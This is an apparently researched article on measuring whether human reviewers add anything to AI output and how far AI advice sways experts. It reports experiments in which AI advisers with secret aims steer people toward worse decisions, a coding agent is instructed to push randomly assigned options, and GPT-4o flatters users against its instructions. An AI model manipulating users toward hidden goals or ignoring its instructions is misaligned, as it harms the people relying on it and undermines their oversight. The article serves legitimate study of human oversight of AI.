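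When the mark was too harsh, teachers left a 22 percent larger error in place if the mark was labeled as an AI's rather than a colleague's, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For instance, if they had left one point of a colleague's three-point error, they would have left 1.22 points of the AI's. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, so the headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is broader than the finding.

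Because the student work and the error were the same under both labels, the AI label must have caused the larger gap. But every teacher saw a wrong mark, so the experiment can't show how much the 5 changed the marks teachers would have given alone. A teacher who leaves most of a colleague's error in place is also a poor check, and the 22 percent does not include that failure.

How well people catch planted errors also depends on which questions the experimenters choose. The reviewer who works alone and has trouble with the same questions as the AI rejects 69 percent of the AI's natural errors. If experimenters instead reverse yes-or-no answers that the AI got right, this reviewer will reject 83 percent of the reversed answers, having agreed with 83 percent of the originals. The reviewer is no better at checking, but the reversed answers are more often on easy questions, whereas the AI's natural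 errors are mostly on hard ones.

Reversing an answer can also make the error easier to spot if the AI's explanation still supports the original answer. Experimenters who write subtle mistakes by hand may make them too hard to spot. Even Beck and colleagues' false emissions figures, which imitated real mistakes by language models, varied greatly in how easy they were to catch, so a study's overall catch rate depends heavily on which errors it includes. It is safer to use errors the AI makes itself. Researchers can run the model several times on each case and, where its answers differ, randomly choose whether a reviewer sees a right answer or a wrong one.

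Planting many errors can make reviewers unusually distrustful, but planting only a few produces little data. Goulas and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving each teacher a single exercise, so no teacher could learn how often the AI erred. But all the teachers of a subject saw the same exercise, so the result for that subject may depend on which exercise was chosen.

### Assigned leans

Researchers can plant an error in the AI's advice only when a decision has a right answer, and many expert decisions don't have one. An analyst can defend more than one way of measuring a farm's productivity. For such decisions, researchers can use an *assigned lean*. They pick two defensible options, toss a coin to choose one, and instruct the AI to favour it.

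Call the options A and B. The effect of the lean is the difference between two groups:

effect = P(chooses A | AI leans to A) − P(chooses A | AI leans to B)

If half of the participants get each lean, the share who go with the AI is:

follow rate = ½ × P(chooses A | AI leans to A) + ½ × [1 − P(chooses A | AI leans to B)]

Doubling the follow rate and subtracting 1 gives the effect:

effect = 2 × follow rate − 1

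When a coin flip decides which of two options the AI favours, people who ignore the AI will still choose the favoured option half the time, so a follow rate of 50 percent means no effect. A follow rate of 86 percent means that the AI favouring an option raised the share of people choosing it by 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option because the AI favoured the other one, the AI's recommendation determined 72 percent of the decisions. People would have made the other 28 percent the same way whatever the AI favoured, and half of those matched its recommendation by chance.

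The shortcut works only if the AI favours each option equally often. If the AI favoured A for 70 percent of people and everybody chose A for their own reasons, the follow rate would be 70 percent and the formula would give an effect of 40 percentage points, even though the AI had no effect. Comparing the two groups directly avoids this error.

### Fifty analysts and a coding agent

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers assigned an AI agent which way to lean in its recommendations. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 people who work in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and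 effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, a coding agent running on the model Claude Opus 4.8.

A long Chinese account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), describes the participants and the task. All of them passed a test of causal inference, and 90 percent rated themselves proficient or expert. They had to evaluate an advisory service at Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative where about 40 percent of members had signed up. The board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by around 3 to 4 percent and to stop it otherwise, but had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make five decisions:

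| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

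Each of the first four could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, no participant suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance.

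The researchers had registered four effects to estimate:

| What the researchers estimated | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Choice of final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

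The first row corresponds to a follow rate of 86 percent. The last row covers people who had already taken a side. When the agent disagreed with them, 60 percent changed sides, which implies that only about 7 percent did so when it agreed. The 7 percent figure helps estimate how often analysts change their minds for other reasons, but it may be too low, because hearing the agent agree probably discouraged second thoughts. This result also rests on only about 46 of the 200 analytical decisions, because in the other 77 percent the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position.

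The lean on the recommendation itself had a much smaller effect, which could be chance. With about 25 people in each group, the effect would have to be nearly 40 points for a simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, by influencing the choices that produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The four leans can combine in 16 ways and there were at most 50 recommendations, so part of the improvement could come from fitting chance patterns in the data. But indirect influence is plausible, because an analyst who lets the agent choose the measure,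 the method, the farms and the weights has little left to decide.

The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started, so they could have chosen the analysis in light of early results. This probably matters little for the main finding. Even if those 17 people had followed every lean, the other 33 would have had to follow about 79 percent of theirs to produce the overall rate, which is an effect of 58 points.

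A more important reservation is that the agent had instructions to advocate. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and an agent that set out both sides might have had much less influence. But agents without such instructions also favor particular options. In a check by the researchers, an uninstructed agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The check had no participants, so it doesn't show how hard an uninstructed agent would push, but it does show why the researchers needed the coin. If all 50 analysts had used the ordinary agent, nearly all of them would have received the same suggestions. If they had then made the same choices, the researchers could not have told whether the agent swayed them or most analysts prefer those options anyway.

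Another 11 people chose to work without AI. Serious errors of method or code appeared in 55 percent of their analyses and 6 percent of the assisted ones, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the assisted group, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The error rates amount to about six unassisted analyses and three assisted ones. Since people chose their own group, the differences may come from who declined the AI. Still, an agent can take over an expert's judgment calls while improving the rest of the work.

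IT之家 also reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect people from the agent's influence. Fifty participants are too few to rule out a modest protective effect. Nearly a third had worked as analysts for two years or less, and all were new to the subject of farming, so specialists in agricultural data might have resisted more.

### Whether persuasion counts as lost independence

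The analysts heard honest arguments for defensible choices and accepted most of them. Scientists also change their methods when good colleagues suggest it, and few people would say they have stopped thinking independently. By Dellsén's standard, experts keep their autonomy if they evaluate the arguments for themselves. The agent argued openly and hid only that its position had been chosen at random, so Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, seems to overstate the result when he describes it as classic subconscious manipulation.

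But by the calculation above, the analyst would have ended up on whichever side the agent took on 72 percent of the decisions. Someone who weighs two arguments and finds one better should not be so easy to persuade of either side, although someone who finds them equally good might reasonably let the agent break the tie.

A manager who reads the report may want to know what the analyst would have chosen without the agent. The lean determines 72 percent of decisions, so the analyst agrees with the agent 100 percent of the time when it favours the option they would have chosen alone, and 72 percent of the time when it favours the other. Because the ratio of these rates is only 1.4, a manager who starts with even odds and learns that the analyst agreed can raise the chance that the analyst would have chosen that option alone from 50 to only 58 percent. The analyst signed honestly and the choice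 is defensible, but their agreement is a very weak second opinion.

This weakness grows when many people use the same agent. Ten teams whose agents all prefer yield per hectare may produce ten matching reports, which a reader could mistake for ten experts independently reaching the same conclusion. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of such a false consensus, including in AI safety research. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks for mistakes will not find the problem, because none of the choices is a mistake.

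The experiment doesn't show how many analysts were persuaded and how many just went along. On 39 percent of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along. Researchers could distinguish the two by also randomizing whether the agent gives reasons or only names its preferred option. If analysts chose that option as often without the reasons as with them, the reasons were not what persuaded them.

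KIberblick compares the agent's early suggestion to an anchor, but no one can say how much weight the suggestion deserved when both options are defensible, so the 86 percent is not a rate of over-reliance. The agent was supposed to drop any position that the data clearly contradicted, so the analysts never had to resist a plainly bad recommendation.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

An experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, published in PNAS in September 2026, did include bad recommendations. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people discussed everyday decisions with an AI adviser. Some decisions were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others were emotional, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be best. The worse options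 included a product with an unwanted subscription and, for the emotional problems, avoidance or self-blame.

Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with one of three advisers. The first adviser was neutral. The second had a secret aim. Its instructions awarded it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options, and none for the best option. The third had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics.

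The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. If 20 percent of people would prefer the inferior option after talking to the neutral adviser, multiplying the odds by five would raise that to 56 percent. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect.

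Unlike the analysts' agents, these advisers moved people toward answers that were worse by design, so the experiment shows harm as well as influence. It is less clear how much of the harm came from bad advice, because the neutral adviser may have helped people find the best option. If so, the gap between the groups also includes the loss of that help. A group with no adviser would separate the two effects. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

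### Whether the AI follows its instructions, and whether participants may know them

Both of these experiments relied on an AI to follow instructions in conversation, which AI systems don't always do. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined all 17,930 turns from the two studies of a randomized trial in which GPT-4o guided people through reflection on their careers. The agent followed rules that are easy to check, such as a length limit. But it praised participants in half of its turns despite instructions not to flatter them, and it was supposed to challenge them gently but almost never did.

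An agent that doesn't always argue for its assigned option will seem less influential than it is. If it argues for that option on only 80 percent of decisions and says nothing on the rest, a measured effect of 40 points implies an effect of 50 points on the decisions where it argued. Researchers should read the transcripts to find out how often the agent failed to argue, but they shouldn't simply drop those decisions. The agent may have failed because the participant had a strong opinion, in which case dropping them would make people look easier to sway than they are.

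The design also works only if participants don't know that the advice is random. People who know this have no reason to follow the advice, so their behaviour would reveal little about how they treat advice they believe is genuine. Researchers need an ethical justification for concealing the randomisation and must explain it to participants afterwards, particularly if the advice was harmful. Concealment can also spoil later experiments, because people who have learned that researchers alter the AI's advice may be suspicious the next time they take part. A general warning that some outputs may be wrong is more honest, but it could make people more alert than they are at work.

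Researchers can reduce the deception by collecting real outputs from two models that disagree and randomly choosing which output each participant sees. The claim that an AI gave the advice is then true. This method works only where models disagree, and the uninstructed agent's consistency suggests that repeated runs of a single model would seldom produce opposing recommendations on a judgment call.

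### Why self-reports cannot replace the design

To say correctly how much the AI influenced them, people would have to know what they would have decided if it had said something else. They never experience that, so asking them is unreliable, though it would be much easier than varying the AI's recommendations.

After the cooperative task, 52 percent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and those who had followed the agent's lean every time were as confident as the rest. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated points that the agent had made, some almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

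The gap is real, but these percentages describe it only roughly. People can justify a recommendation without saying where their reasons came from, and leaving out the source is not the same as denying it. The 15 percent therefore shows how little a reader of the explanations would learn about the agent's part, not whether the analysts were aware of it. The 77 percent probably includes some people who would have made the same points anyway, because the argument for measuring yield per hectare is a standard one. Near-verbatim wording is better evidence of copying. The 52 percent who felt that the recommendation was more their own were only a slight majority.

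*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the Greek teachers expressed distrust of AI yet let more of its harsh errors stand. Musso and Kappes found a similar mismatch between attitudes and behaviour, in that people who trusted AI less were no less influenced by its investment advice.

Ratings of helpfulness give some information about an adviser's aims, but not enough. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 97.5 percent of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8 and 78.9 percent for the two misaligned ones. The share of people who didn't call the adviser helpful was five to eight times as high for the misaligned advisers, and a few people mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. A company that investigated every complaint might eventually find the problem, but one that looked only at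 average satisfaction would see that about 80 percent of users or more called each adviser helpful.

Even a well-run experiment with random advice gives only an average for a group. An analyst who ignored the agent would still match all four of its analytical leans one time in 16, so a match doesn't prove that the analyst was swayed. Over ten decisions, that chance falls to about one in 1,000. An employer who wants to know whether an individual reviewer is swayed would need to vary the advice on many of that reviewer's decisions.

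## Testing whether the human verdict adds information to the AI's

An experiment with random advice can show that an AI sways people, but not whether their verdicts still add information to the AI's output. The direct test is whether a person's verdict and the AI's output together predict the correct answer better than the output alone.

### The null hypothesis

Call the AI's output A, the human verdict H and the truth Y. The human verdict adds nothing if, for every combination of A and H:

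P(Y | A, H) = P(Y | A)

Statisticians call this independence of H and Y given A. It is the null hypothesis, which the data must contradict before anyone can conclude that the person adds information.

The null hypothesis is true for a person who always copies the AI, because their verdict never varies among cases with the same AI output and so cannot be related to the truth in those cases. It is also true for a person who copies the AI but reverses its answer whenever a die lands on six, because the die lands on six equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts, the null hypothesis is true exactly when Goldman's ratio is 1 for each output the AI can give.

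A has to include everything the person saw of the AI's output. Suppose an AI calls 100 answers correct, 50 with 95 percent confidence and 50 with 60 percent, and these confidence figures are accurate. A reviewer approves the first 50 and rejects the others without reading any. If the analyst records only the AI's verdicts, the reviewer's verdicts will seem to add information, because 95 percent of the approved answers are correct and only 60 percent of the rejected ones are. But they add no information beyond the confidence figures. Written explanations are harder to account for, because a reviewer may react to hesitant wording that the analyst never recorded.

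### Swapping verdicts between similar cases

Alur and colleagues designed a test of this kind, which they call ExpertTest. It holds some information X constant. To test a verdict against an AI's output, the analyst uses that output as X:

1. Pair up cases with the same X, or with values as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the human verdicts on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two human verdicts.
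4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000.
6. Find the share of these shuffled data sets that have fewer errors than the original, with a coin toss to settle ties. With many repetitions, this share is effectively the p-value.

If the person knows nothing about the truth beyond X, it makes no difference which case in a pair gets which verdict, and the original data should look like any of the shuffled sets. If the swaps nearly always add errors, the person could tell apart cases that X does not distinguish.

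With yes-or-no verdicts, most pairs have no effect on the result. A swap changes the number of errors only if the two cases received different verdicts and their correct answers also differ. In one analysis by Alur and colleagues, six of 100 pairs of patients met this condition, and the human verdicts were correct in five of the six. Coin tosses would get all six right one time in 64 and exactly five right, which ties the human result, six times in 64. Counting half of the ties gives a p-value of 4/64, or about 0.06. The reported p-value was 0.061.

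The test therefore needs many cases when the AI is accurate. If an AI calls 200 answers correct and is right about 95 percent of them, pairing the answers at random will give 100 pairs, of which only about 9.5 will contain one right and one wrong answer. A reviewer who accepts 92 percent of the right answers and 35 percent of the wrong ones would accept only the right answer in about 5.7 of these mixed pairs and only the wrong answer in about 0.3, which is usually just enough to reject the null hypothesis. For a reviewer who accepts 85 and 65 percent, the counts would be about 2.8 and 0.9. That reviewer also adds information, but the test would probably miss it, so a high p-value from a small study is poor evidence of copying.

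### Emergency doctors and a risk score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. They compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score calculated from nine facts about the patient.

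The doctors admitted 86 percent of patients, though only about 42 percent had one of these outcomes. Their decisions were right 55 percent of the time, while admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79 percent of the time. But that rule would have sent home 27 percent of the patients who needed the hospital. The doctors sent home about 1 percent of those patients, and much of their inaccuracy came from admitting others as a precaution.

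The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in 2. The p-value was below 0.001, so the doctors very probably knew something beyond the nine facts. This may have been whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not included in the score. The p-value does not show that this knowledge was extensive, since only 44 of the 1,000 pairs affected it.

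The test assumes that the doctor's decision does not affect the outcome. Here, admission could affect it, because a patient at home may recover from a bleed that a hospital would have treated urgently. Alur and colleagues argue that two things greatly reduce this problem: a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on urgent treatment, and they counted patients who were sent home and came back. The effect of admission could still explain a few of the 42 pairs.

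### Holding constant the AI's output or the AI's data

The emergency-room analysis compared patients with the same nine facts, which is stricter than comparing patients with the same score. Two patients can get the same score for different reasons, such as a fast pulse in one and a low haemoglobin level in the other. If a doctor knows only the nine facts but weighs them better than the scoring formula, the doctor's decisions add information among patients with the same score but not among patients with the same nine facts, because a better formula could do the same job.

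Holding the AI's output constant shows whether a person improves on that particular AI, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether doctors should check its current tool. If the hospital is instead deciding whether a better tool could replace the doctors' check, holding the data constant is more useful, because it shows whether a person has information that no algorithm could extract from those data.

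For essays, proofs and code, usually only the comparison by output is practical, because no two cases have the same data. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their pairing method does not suit cases described by many variables. As an alternative, they mention training one statistical model to predict the truth from X and another to predict it from X and the human verdict, then comparing how well the two predict new cases.

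### College advisers, whose judgments are actions

Many professionals try to change an outcome rather than predict it. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the swap test to college advisers at Georgia State University. In a randomized trial, specially trained advisers had used software that flagged students at academic risk. After each meeting, they recorded which of 20 kinds of help they had given. The analysis covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

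Schechtman and colleagues paired students with similar administrative records, because the software's past risk predictions were no longer available. They then swapped the advisers' actions within pairs. Five kinds of help were significantly related to how students did. Students who got help with a degree plan were more likely to have high grades, and those who got a recommended schedule were more likely to stay enrolled. The other three kinds, such as advice about problems with progress, were associated with lower grades, most likely because advisers gave this help to students who were already in trouble.

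These five kinds of help made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions. The researchers therefore estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were potentially "expertly targeted", meaning that the adviser used information the algorithm lacked to choose help that suited the student. "Potentially" matters because the estimate counts every use of the five kinds, including any routine ones.

The results are also harder to interpret when the human's decision can change the outcome. If a prediction doesn't affect the outcome, the two can be related only if the forecaster knows something. But an adviser's help can be related to the outcome simply because it works, even if it is given at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of students, actions and outcomes cannot by themselves separate these explanations. The students who ask for a schedule may also be the ones who already intend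 to return. The advisers' written notes do show that they used personal information. One adviser, for example, planned classes in nearby buildings for a student whose medical condition made long walks impossible. The same problem arises in code review if a rejection leads someone to fix the code before anyone tests it.

### Measuring how much a verdict adds

A p-value shows whether a verdict adds information but not how much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure the amount by what the information is worth to an ideal decision-maker. This imaginary person knows exactly how each signal relates to the truth and always makes the best possible choice. If R is the average payoff the decision-maker can achieve with a given set of signals, then:

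Value of the AI's output = R(A) − R(no signals)

Value that the human verdict adds = R(A and H) − R(A)

For a probability estimate, a common payoff is 1 minus the squared error. Return to the AI that answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and assume that half the answers are yes. With no signals, the best estimate is always 50 percent, and the payoff is 0.75. The AI's answer raises it to 0.84. The three groups of reviewers who worked with this AI in the earlier example add the following:

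| Reviewer | Agrees when AI is right / wrong | Value added to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 90% / 90% | 0 |
| Unassisted | 70% / 30% | 0.017 |
| Selective | 92% / 35% | 0.053 |

Unlike Goldman's ratio, this measure counts disagreement as well as agreement, and selective reviewers add three times as much as unassisted ones.

In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) applied their method to an existing experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or faked by AI. Each person gave a probability before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers compared each source of information with the value an ideal decision-maker could achieve using the AI's predictions, the human answers and seven features of the videos, such as a flickering face. The AI's predictions alone provided about 65 percent of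 this value, unassisted human answers about 15 percent and assisted answers about 30 percent.

People who copied the AI exactly would have kept the whole 65 percent. Simple overconfidence can't explain the shortfall, because the ideal decision-maker knows about any consistent error in people's answers and corrects for it. The assisted answers contained less information about the videos than the AI predictions on the screen did. People can lose information by mixing the AI's prediction with a vague impression of their own, because neither can then be clearly recovered from the final number.

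The three percentages do not show how much people added to the AI. The 30 percent could lie entirely within the AI's 65 percent, or mostly outside it. People and the AI used different features, which suggests that people added something. For example, the AI made much better use of flickering faces. In a separate analysis of chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' written reports added value to the predictions of all five AI models they tested, and each model added value to the reports.

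They also tested whether the measure can predict which AI will help people more. In an experiment with 421 participants, two AIs estimated house prices about equally well, but one used two facts about each house that the researchers had made meaningless to the participants. That AI's predictions reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other AI. The difference was larger, 6.9 points compared with 5.3, when an explanation also highlighted where the AI knew something that people did not. The researchers created this difference in knowledge themselves, so it remains to be seen how well the method works where no one has done so.

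### Information that never changes a decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a person can add information without being useful. An organisation acts on the evidence it has, and a human verdict helps only if it would change the action.

Suppose an AI calls an answer correct, with an 80 percent chance of being right, and an organisation must approve or reject the answer. Agreement from a selective reviewer raises the chance to 91 percent, and disagreement lowers it to 33 percent. Let *g* be the reward for approving a correct answer and *b* the reward for rejecting a wrong one, with nothing for mistakes. Approval is then the better action if the chance that the answer is correct exceeds b / (g + b):

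| g | b | Approve above | AI alone (80%) | Reviewer agrees (91%) | Reviewer disagrees (33%) | Value of asking the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Approve | Approve | Reject | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 17% | Approve | Approve | Approve | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 83% | Reject | Approve | Reject | 0.39 |

The reviewer knows the same amount in every row. If approving a correct answer is worth five times as much as rejecting a wrong one, the organisation should approve the answer regardless of the reviewer's opinion, so asking is a waste of time. If the ratio is reversed, the reviewer's agreement reverses the decision and is very valuable.

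Shah and colleagues define *boundary regret* as the loss from sticking with the AI's preferred action after learning the human verdict. They prove that its average equals the value of consulting the person. The average is zero if no possible verdict would make another action better.

The researchers tested the idea with 500 chest X-rays, an AI classifier and five radiologists, who each judged five conditions. For each radiologist, the majority view of the other four served as the correct answer. The researchers estimated how much information each radiologist's judgment added on each X-ray and how much it improved the decision. The correlation between these two estimates was 0.48 on average when both kinds of mistake counted equally. It was −0.05 when missing a disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, and −0.11 when a false alarm counted five times as much as missing a disease.

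In that last situation, the radiologists' judgments could change a decision in only seven of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Even among the tenth of X-rays on which a radiologist and the AI disagreed most, 97.4 percent had an estimated decision value of zero. The researchers chose the rewards to show this effect, so it may be smaller in real hospitals.

The distinction matters when human time is scarce. With equal costs and enough time to review a tenth of the X-rays, choosing those with the highest expected decision value raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, while choosing those on which the radiologist would probably add the most information raised it by about half as much. Choosing those on which the AI was closest to the decision threshold raised it by 7.4 points, so an organisation could get most of the benefit without modelling its reviewers.

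Shah and colleagues are right that an information test cannot by itself justify the cost of a review. But a verdict that would not change a decision alone may change it when combined with others. With equal rewards, one unassisted reviewer's disagreement lowers the chance that the AI is right from 80 to 63 percent, and the organisation should still approve. If a second such reviewer also disagrees, and their errors are independent, the chance falls to 42 percent and the organisation should reject. Costs can change too, so verdicts that had no effect on the decision at the time are worth recording.

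### Counting the same evidence twice

AI help can make a person's judgment worse even when the AI has something new to contribute. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of sick patients and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy ones. A flag from either, considered by itself, means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If they rely on separate evidence, flags from both mean an 83 percent chance. But if the AI based its flag entirely on the same test result as the doctor, the chance is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who overlooks this overlap makes the error called correlation neglect, as did the radiologists who treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as separate evidence.

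Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of a person who makes this mistake. The person and the AI each estimate a number from a collection of small clues, and the *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The accuracy of each source is expressed as a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If the precisions of the person, the AI and the information available beforehand are *h*, *a* and *p*, and T = p + h + a, then the average squared error of a person who ignores the overlap is:

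error = 1/T + 2λa/T²

The first term is the error that the person would have if there were no overlap. The second is the cost of the overlap, partly because the AI offers less that is new and partly because the person counts the shared clues twice. Here are some results with p = h = 1 and an overlap of 0.7:

| AI's precision | Person alone | Person who ignores the overlap | AI alone | Best combination of both |
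|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.714 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.470 | 0.435 | 0.431 |

The weakest AI increases the person's error, although someone who allowed for the overlap would benefit from it. An AI as good as the person helps a little, and with a better one, the person does worse than the AI alone. In this model, an AI of any strength helps if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI increases error if the overlap is above that.

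Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than a person using it, unless people learn to allow for the overlap. This follows from their assumption that people ignore the overlap completely, however good the AI becomes. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse than the AI alone.

Double counting makes the person less accurate, and it can also hide what they know, depending on the form of the answer. In the model, the person's final estimate is a fixed mixture of their own estimate and the AI's, so an analyst who has the AI's estimate can recover the person's own. The analyst can't do this with a yes-or-no verdict. If the AI confidently recommends approval and the reviewer gives it too much weight, the reviewer will approve whether or not they noticed a problem, and the approval adds almost no information to the AI's recommendation.

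### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

People can also give the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked members of the American public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65 percent were. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, calibrated so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it rated 70 percent likely to be true were true. Participants could look things up online and earned more for accurate answers.

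In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each. People were right 73.5 percent of the time and the AI 73.3 percent, but on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it gave a probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better by following it.

The second stage compared several ways of dividing the work:

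| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People judge everything with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI judges everything | 73.3% |
| AI judges when confident; people judge the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI judges when confident; people judge the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate a statistical model could be if it combined the AI's probability with the answers of people who had seen that probability. It would be right 75.3 percent of the time, two percentage points more than the AI alone. The assisted answers therefore added information to the AI's, but people did not make full use of that information in their own verdicts.

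The main reason was overconfidence. In the first stage, 29 percent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The researchers estimated that correcting participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment instead gave the AI too little weight and showed no sign of overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, though two experiments on such different tasks cannot settle this.

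Overconfidence can help a manager who wants a check on the AI. A person who relies heavily on their own evidence makes more mistakes, but their verdict reveals more about that evidence than a verdict from someone who defers to the AI. Dividing the work avoids this trade-off. When people judged only the uncertain statements, hiding the AI's probability prevented it from swaying their verdicts and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

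Seeing the AI's predictions also made people work less. They consulted outside sources on 63 percent of statements when they saw the AI's probability and 69 percent when they didn't, and spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48. The effect was much stronger when the AI's prediction was confident. In the first stage, people spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 percent chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50 percent chance.

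People who put in less effort could have less to add, especially when the AI is confidently wrong, but the measured loss was small. On statements the AI rated very likely to be false, the chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by an estimated 2.7 percentage points. Over all statements, it barely changed. Reviewers who work with the same AI for months might reduce their effort more than people who judged 40 statements for a bonus.

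The August 2026 version of the paper also estimates what would happen with a much better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the web, was right on 86.4 percent of a sample of the statements. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right only 83.0 percent of the time. If people judged only the 14 percent of statements on which they are expected to do better than the AI, and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy would be 86.7 percent, 0.3 points higher than the AI alone.

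## When the answer key is missing or was made with the AI

Every accuracy figure in the fact-checking experiment depends on a list of which statements were true. Researchers seldom have a list they can be sure of, so they use a reference standard. Any mistakes in it affect every measure that needs the truth, including plain accuracy, Goldman's ratio and the swap test.

Mistakes that the labels share with the AI do the most damage. A person who copies such a mistake is scored as right, and a person who catches it is scored as wrong. Take the AI from the earlier example, which answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the same three groups of reviewers. Suppose the labels repeat some of the AI's errors but are otherwise correct, and that reviewers find the repeated errors as easy to catch as the others:

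| Measured accuracy | Correct labels | Labels that repeat half of the AI's errors | Labels copied from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Unassisted reviewers | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Copying reviewers | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| Selective reviewers | 86.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% |

With correct labels, copying reviewers are 4 points more accurate than unassisted ones, and selective reviewers are 16.6 points more accurate. If the labels repeat half of the AI's errors, these gains become 16 and 17.6 points, so the two groups appear almost equally accurate. Once the labels repeat more than about 57 percent of the errors, the copying reviewers score higher. In the last column, "accuracy" is the rate of agreement with the AI.

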